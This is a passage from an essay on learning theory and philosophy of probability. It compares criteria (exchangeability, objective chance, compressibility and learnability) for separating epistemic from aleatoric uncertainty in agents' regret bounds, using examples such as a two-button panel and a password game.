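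Schwarz's main argument for this approach is that it explains why people can learn about chances from outcomes. If the chance of heads were a separate, basic fact about the world, it would be unclear why outcomes should reveal it, since a coin biased towards heads can still land tails every time. On de Finetti's account, Bayes' rule for learning about $\theta$ follows from the symmetry of the forecaster's beliefs. Machine-learning researchers use the same idea. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) equates uncertainty about $\theta$ with uncertainty about outcomes not yet observed.

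The theorem does not cover a one-time hazard, because there is no infinite sequence behind it. The two-button panel shows how its conclusion can fail. Exactly one button works, and it is equally likely to be either, so the pair is exchangeable. But if each button independently worked with probability $\theta$, and $\theta$ averaged 1/2, both would work with probability at least 1/4, rather than 0, because the average of $\theta^2$ is at least the square of the average of $\theta$.

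One could instead imagine the panel as the first in an endless row, with $\theta$ as the share of panels whose left button works. If the factory wires every panel the same way, $\theta$ is either 0 or 1, and the uncertainty comes from ignorance. If it tosses a fair coin for each panel, $\theta$ is 1/2, and the uncertainty comes from chance. The agent has only one panel, and its left button has a 1/2 probability of working in both cases. The probability of a single outcome determines only the average of $\theta$, which is why all three partitions of the belief about action B were consistent with a 10% chance of ruin.

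In *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, Schwarz also doubts that rational beliefs about long sequences are exchangeable. The example is a sequence that alternates between heads and tails for 20 flips. Most people would expect heads next, but they wouldn't after an irregular sequence with the same ten heads and ten tails. Exchangeability requires the same forecast in both cases. According to *Exchangeable Processes*, a stationary process (one whose probabilities don't depend on when one starts watching) is exchangeable exactly when forecasts depend only on the frequencies of past events.

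As a repair, Schwarz suggests putting a finite list of patterned sequences into a separate part of the belief and treating the rest as a mixture of independent flips. Schwarz also argues that agents with limited computing power need some symmetry. There are about 1.1 quadrillion possible sequences of 50 flips, far too many for an agent to store a probability for each. The agent can instead store a belief about $\theta$ as two numbers and add 1 to one of them after each flip. This is a good reason to use the mixture for long sequences, but it doesn't help classify a single press of a button.

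### Objective chance

Another approach looks for the line in the world instead of in anyone's beliefs. An uncertainty is then aleatoric only if the outcome has an objective chance strictly between 0 and 1. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1980 that such chances should guide belief, a rule he called the Principal Principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* explains it, people who know the chance of an outcome, and nothing else relevant, should be exactly that confident that it will happen:

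$$\mathrm{Cr}(A\mid\text{the chance of }A\text{ is }x)=x,$$

where $\mathrm{Cr}$ is a person's degree of belief. Someone who doesn't know the chance should average over the possible values, weighting each by its probability.

For the panel, this criterion's result depends on when the working button is determined. If a coin flip has already determined it, the chance that the left button works is now 0 or 1, and the agent does not know which. If a truly random device determines it at the moment of the press, the chance is 1/2. The result therefore depends on whether a mentor could already know which button works.

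Subjectivists reply that only the overall probabilities guide choice. Suppose one person knows that action B has a 10% chance of causing ruin, and another gives a 10% probability to the hypothesis that B is certain to cause ruin. By the Principal Principle, both should be 10% confident of ruin, so both should take B if they want the highest expected reward. They might act differently if they could take B repeatedly, but only because they would then give different probabilities to longer histories.

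*Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, an essay that follows de Finetti and the philosopher Brian Skyrms, argues that people can keep the useful parts of reasoning about chance without assuming that chances exist. For example, when a doctor says a treatment has a 60% chance of success, the number can express the doctor's beliefs about a series of similar patients rather than a physical property of the treatment.

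This argument shows only that an agent doesn't need objective chances to choose, and such chances may still exist. Commenters on the essay objected that quantum mechanics may involve real chances, and a coauthor agreed that de Finetti's theorem doesn't rule them out. Chance is fundamental in some versions of quantum mechanics, while others, such as Bohmian mechanics, are deterministic. A designer who classified hazards by objective chance might therefore have to settle an open question in physics, even though the answer would not change which action has the highest expected reward.

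### Compressibility and the password game

Kosoy's proposal in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* starts from a problem with regret bounds unrelated to traps. In the example, an agent at a terminal enters an $n$-digit binary password one digit at a time. If the password is wrong, the agent starts again. If it is right, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step while it stays logged in. It receives no reward in any other state.

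The game is easy to recover from, because an agent that knows the password can log in from any state within about $2n$ steps. It is also short to describe, since a description needs only the rules and the $n$ digits. One might therefore expect some algorithm to have a regret of at most order

$$K^a D^b T^c,\qquad c<1,$$

where $D$ is the diameter, $T$ is the number of steps, and $K$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length of the shortest program that describes it. $K$ measures how much information the agent has to learn. In bandit problems, there are bounds of this kind that grow with the square root of that information.

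No algorithm can achieve such a bound in the password game. In $2^n$ steps, an agent can try at most $2^n/n$ passwords, so its chance of finding the right one is at most $1/n$. For large $n$, its regret is therefore close to $2^n$. But $K$ and $D$ grow only in proportion to $n$, so the proposed bound is about $2^{cn}$ times a power of $n$, which is far smaller than $2^n$.

With a 40-digit password, an agent needs about 550 billion attempts on average, or 700,000 years at one digit per second. If $K$ is 140 and $D$ is 80, a proposed bound of $\sqrt{KDT}$ would limit regret to about 100 million over a trillion steps, but the agent should expect to lose nearly a trillion. The average regret per step still goes to zero over a long enough horizon, so the game is learnable, but far too slowly to be useful.

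Kosoy concludes that a good guarantee has to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty correctly. A random password has no pattern, so the agent can find it only by brute force, and Kosoy proposes to count it as aleatoric. The modeller then replaces the $2^n$ hypotheses, one for each password, with a single hypothesis in which the password is random. The competitor knows how the terminal works but, like the agent, has to guess the password, so an agent that learns the rules can keep up with it.

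To apply this to other environments, one needs a general way to separate structure from random detail. Kosoy uses sophistication, a concept from algorithmic statistics. Any string $x$ can be written as the output of a program $Q$ that runs on an input $y$. Consider only programs that halt on every input, and only pairs that are within $c$ bits of the shortest possible description. The sophistication of $x$ is the length of the shortest program in any such pair:

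$$\mathrm{soph}_c(x)=\min\big\{|Q|:\ Q(y)=x,\ |Q|+|y|\le K(x)+c\big\}.$$

The program holds the structure and the input holds the random detail. For a million coin tosses, the program copies its input, so the complexity is about a million bits but the sophistication is very low. A million zeros have low complexity and low sophistication. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, give the intermediate example of a random string followed by an equally long string of zeros. A short program can copy the random half from its input and add the zeros. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) describes sophistication as the least planning that must have gone into producing a string. In the password game, the program contains the rules of the terminal and the input is the password.

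Kosoy hopes for a regret bound that treats the two parts differently. If $S$ is the environment's sophistication, $K-S$ is the amount of random information. An agent can learn structure from experience but has to search for random digits by brute force, so the bound might have a form such as

$$S^a D^b T^c\,2^{d(K-S)},$$

where $d$ is another constant. A complicated environment would then be cheap to learn if its complexity came from structure. This is a conjecture, and Kosoy gives no proof that any algorithm achieves a bound of this kind. Kosoy also mentions a different solution by Ronca and De Giacomo, who assume that an agent acting at random has a high probability of reaching every state. That excludes password games, but Kosoy considers the assumption too restrictive.

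Compressibility can't classify the two-button panel. Vereshchagin and Shen note that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and that it is defined only up to an additive constant, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. The position of the working button is a single bit, which could be built into the program in one language and left in the input in another, and the total length would be within the allowed margin either way. The result also depends on $c$, and Kosoy leaves open how to choose it.

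Some longer strings are difficult too. *Meaningful Information* shows that in some strings all the information is structure, with no random part. An environment described by such a string would have no aleatoric part to set aside. Vereshchagin and Shen show that these strings are very unlikely to come from a simple random process, and they consider it a philosophical question whether any occur in the real world.

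A more practical problem is that Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for how long a program takes to run. A pseudorandom number generator can turn a 100-bit seed into a million digits that look like coin tosses. Their complexity is not much more than 100 bits, so an agent with unlimited computing power could work out the seed from the early digits and predict the rest, but an agent that can't search through $2^{100}$ seeds would have to treat the digits as noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses pseudorandom generators to argue that a useful measure of information has to account for the observer's computing limits. Under such a measure, the line between structure and noise would be in a different place for a small drone than for a data center.

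### Partitions that the agent can learn

Kosoy has also proposed choosing the partition by whether the agent can learn it. The modeller keeps the mixture environment fixed and writes it as a weighted set of hypotheses for which the minimum Bayesian regret goes to zero as the horizon grows. Uncertainty is then epistemic if the agent can resolve it in time to use what it learns, and aleatoric otherwise.

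The regret vanishes only if the best attainable value becomes affine across the hypotheses in the long-horizon limit, meaning that the value of any mixture of the hypotheses equals the weighted average of their separate values. Let $w$ be the weight of the good-river hypothesis, under which the delivery drone's river route is on time on 90% of days instead of 30%. A competitor who knows which hypothesis is true averages $0.5+0.4w$, a straight line. A drone that makes only one delivery can get $\max(0.5,\,0.3+0.6w)$, which is flat up to $w=1/3$ and then rises. Over more days, late deliveries from trying the river matter less, and the drone's curve approaches the competitor's line.

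In the two-button example, let $w$ be the weight on the hypothesis that the left button works. The competitor always gets 1, and the agent gets $\max(w,\,1-w)$. The agent's value is a V-shaped function of $w$ at every horizon, so a longer horizon does not close the gap between them.

If the long-run regret is zero for one set of nonzero weights, it is zero for all of them, so it is enough to check one set. With two hypotheses, the agent's value is a convex function of $w$, so its graph never rises above the straight line between its endpoints. If the graph touched that line at one point in the middle but fell below it at another, a segment from the lower point to the endpoint beyond the touching point would pass below the touching point. That is impossible, because the graph of a convex function can't rise above a segment between two of its points.

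Only one description of the panel passes this test. If the left button works with probability $p$ under some hypothesis, the competitor gets $\max(p,\,1-p)$ under that hypothesis. This is more than 1/2 unless $p$ is exactly 1/2, so the panel must be a fair coin toss under every hypothesis.

More than one partition can pass the test. In the A/B example, any set of hypotheses passes if each gives B at most a 0.2 chance of ruin. Kosoy expects many partitions to pass in a typical case, and a single hypothesis containing all the uncertainty always passes. Passing also does not mean that the agent learns which hypothesis is true. If B's chance of ruin is 0 under one hypothesis and 0.2 under the other, an agent that takes B once and survives still does not know which is correct.

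Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1997), in *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning*, remove some of this freedom by adding a second requirement to learnability. They study an observer who makes forecasts but takes no actions, and call a partition learnable if the observer's forecasts eventually match those of someone who knows the true hypothesis. The second requirement is that each hypothesis follow a pattern, meaning that someone who knows the hypothesis gains nothing from past observations when forecasting the distant future.

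For a coin of unknown bias, a single hypothesis that averages over all biases is learnable but doesn't follow a pattern, because a long run of heads would change the forecast. Hypotheses that each list every future flip do follow a pattern, but the observer can never learn which one is true. Only the hypotheses that specify the coin's bias meet both requirements. Jackson and colleagues prove that a partition of this kind exists, and is essentially unique, if the process is asymptotically mixing, which roughly means that once the observer has seen enough, a few more observations hardly change the forecast for the distant future. A process that keeps introducing new coins of unknown bias doesn't qualify, because there is always something important the observer hasn't had a chance to learn.

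Jackson and colleagues' criterion classifies the uncertainty about the panel differently from Kosoy's. An observer who watches an agent press the left button will see a reward either every day or never, and the first day reveals which. Jackson and colleagues' definitions therefore make "the left button works" and "the right button works" separate hypotheses, so the uncertainty is epistemic. The agent learns the same fact, but too late to use it. If the button affected only the first day, the descriptions would be equivalent under their theory, because it compares forecasts of the distant future. They illustrate this with a sequence of fair coin flips in which the first flip can also be described as coming from one of two biased coins.

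### Does learnability define the hazard away?

A critic could object that choosing a partition because its regret vanishes removes the hazard only by definition. On the panel and in the A/B example, a learnable partition brings the minimum regret to zero but leaves the agent's risk unchanged.

The objection is correct if someone presents the resulting bound as evidence of safety. But Kosoy proposes learnable partitions to define how much data an agent needs, and treats certifying safety as a separate problem. For measuring data requirements, it makes sense to leave out facts that the agent could never discover in time. On the panel, the best possible learner and one that learns nothing would both have a regret of 1/2.

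Merging the two hypotheses into a fair coin toss can still hide from the designer that a person who has seen the wiring could raise the agent's value from 1/2 to 1. If the agent can ask such a person before it presses a button, the original two hypotheses become learnable under the criterion, because one question reveals which button works and the delay is negligible over a long horizon. The designer therefore has to list the available sources of help before choosing the partition.

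### Where the criteria disagree

The table compares the criteria on a panel where the agent has one press and nobody to ask. Learnability is in Kosoy's sense.

| Criterion | Status of the working button's position | Minimum Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Undetermined, because there is no longer sequence | 0 or 1/2 |
| Objective chance, position already fixed | Ignorance | 1/2 |
| Objective chance, position random until the press | Chance | 0 |
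| Compressibility | Undetermined, because it is only one bit | 0 or 1/2 |
| Learnability | Chance | 0 |

The criteria agree more often when there are many panels. Suppose the agent gets one press on each of a million panels, each press affects only that day's reward, and the factory tossed a fair coin to wire each panel. Symmetry among the panels gives $\theta=1/2$, so the wiring of each panel counts as chance. It also counts as chance under compressibility, because a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no short description, and under learnability, because the agent can't learn anything about the next panel from earlier ones. The wiring still counts as ignorance under objective chance, because the factory has already tossed the coins. The agent can expect about 500,000 rewards, and no single press matters much. On the original panel, where one press decides everything, two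 of the criteria give no answer and the other two can give opposite answers.
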